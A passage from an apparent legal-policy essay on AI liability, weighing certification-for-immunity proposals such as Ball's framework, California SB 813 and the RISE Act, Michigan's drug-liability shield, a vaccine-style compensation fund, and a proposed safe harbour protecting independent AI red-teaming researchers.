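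The leniency given to these audits would be harder to copy for AI testing. Environmental auditors check a plant against written rules, while AI testers often look for hazards that no rule describes. Chemical plants also expect inspectors, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that leniency depends on that expectation. No inspector visits an AI developer to check how its chatbot treats suicidal users. Pressure on developers comes mainly from private lawsuits, which the AI proposals would limit.

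### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

The best-known proposal is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025). It would have the government authorise several competing private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would get protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Ball thinks these bodies would adapt faster than a single government regulator. They would supervise whole companies instead of individual models, so their checks could cover the internal-only models that Transluce can't publish results about.

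Ball's protection is narrower than it sounds. It would probably end the stroke patient's claim against OpenAI, because a criminal misused the model to attack the hospital. It would not block the state attorneys general from bringing claims under consumer protection law, which Ball leaves unchanged. The Raines' case would be harder to classify. OpenAI has already pleaded that Adam misused ChatGPT, and under Ball's scheme the whole case could depend on what "misuse" means.

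California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with the support of Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow. Under the bill, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee that year. California did pass SB 53 in 2025, but it gives developers no such protection.

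US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI tools, provided the developers publish a model card and the specifications that guide the model's behaviour. Because the protection depends on publishing documents, not on passing an outside test, it raises the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified, that a developer with less to disclose can comply more easily.

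A milder alternative is a *presumption of reasonable care*. The court would assume that a certified developer had been careful, but the plaintiff could still win by proving otherwise. Plaintiffs would keep their right to discovery, and a private test report that contradicted the certificate would be especially valuable to them. The presumption would therefore reassure company lawyers less than full protection. Since 2018, Ohio has had a rule between the two for data breaches. A company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence to claims that poor security caused the breach, but it has to prove that it followed the framework.

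Developers will also join a voluntary scheme only if joining costs them less than staying out. Suppose certification requires the $200,000 test and, when necessary, the $2 million safeguard. Joining then costs the developer $400,000 on average. If courts catch only half of the failures to test, staying out costs $250,000, and the developer will stay out. If certification also saved the developer $200,000 in expected legal fees, staying out would cost $450,000, and it would join. Weak liability therefore makes a shield less attractive, and a state that wants developers to accept certification may first have to raise the expected cost of lawsuits for those that refuse.

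### What victims would lose

A legal shield can deprive injured people of evidence, compensation or both. In 1995, for example, Michigan barred most product liability claims over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims across the country, but Michigan patients generally could not sue.

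The Michigan law had an exception for companies that misled the FDA, but patients could hardly use it. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the exception applied only if the federal government itself had found the deception. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023. The same problem could arise if a certified AI developer withheld a bad result from its certifier. Plaintiffs would have the strongest reason to uncover that result, but they would no longer have a lawsuit in which to ask for it.

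Supporters of a shield can reply that victims lose nothing if the evidence would not otherwise exist. In the first example, a developer liable only for what it knew runs no test, so there is no report, and its victims bear $500,000 of expected harm without compensation. If a shield leads the developer to test and install a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks, the expected harm falls to $50,000. Potential victims are then much better off, even if nobody can sue over the remaining attacks.

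The reply is sound if the developer would not otherwise have tested. But American law already holds developers responsible for what they should have known, large developers already test for catastrophic risks, and the survey of state audit laws found no sign that secrecy led to more audits. Where a developer would have tested anyway, the shield only disadvantages the people that developer injures. The reply is stronger for tests that developers now avoid, perhaps including long studies of vulnerable users. A legislature could limit protection to such tests and, as Oregon does, withdraw it from a company that fails to act on the results.

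A state could also exempt developers from punitive damages but still make them pay for the harm. The exemption might apply to a developer that invited an independent test, told the state what it found and promptly repaired the flaw. The report would remain available in discovery. This is close to what the EPA did when it waived penalties but opposed secrecy, and it would reduce the legal risk that developers take on by testing. In an earlier paper, from 2000, Pfaff and Sanchirico made the related argument that fines should depend on how hard a company had investigated itself. Because regulators often can't observe that effort, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested using signs such as whether the company reported and corrected the problem.

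Compensation doesn't have to come from lawsuits. In 1986 Congress restricted suits against vaccine makers and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. A similar fund for AI would answer the objection that injured people would go uncompensated. It would not replace discovery, because people who don't have to prove fault have little reason to find out what the developer knew.

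### A safe harbour for testers

Another proposal with a similar name would protect independent researchers instead. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call on developers to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. Safety tests often require getting around a model's safeguards, but developers' terms of service typically forbid this. Researchers who do it can lose access to the model or face legal threats, and Longpre and colleagues argue that fear of these consequences discourages testing. They consider existing research access programmes a poor substitute because the companies choose who gets in.

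"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI developers make two commitments. The first, a legal commitment, would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical commitment, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension and give them a way to appeal. Neither would give a developer any defence if someone injured by its model sued.

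Copyright law is part of the problem because a federal statute restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. The Office concluded that the main obstacles, such as account bans and terms of service, did not come from the statute. An exemption would not have removed those obstacles, so researchers still depend largely on what each developer promises.

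For developers, this safe harbour would probably increase the legal risk from test findings. More outsiders would send them reports, and each report would be evidence that the developer had been told of a hazard by a particular date. Developers would also find it harder to defend not knowing about a flaw. If a graduate student with an ordinary account found it in a weekend, a plaintiff's expert would no longer have to speculate about whether a careful developer could have done so. In the earlier example, this raises *q* without depriving anyone of evidence or compensation.
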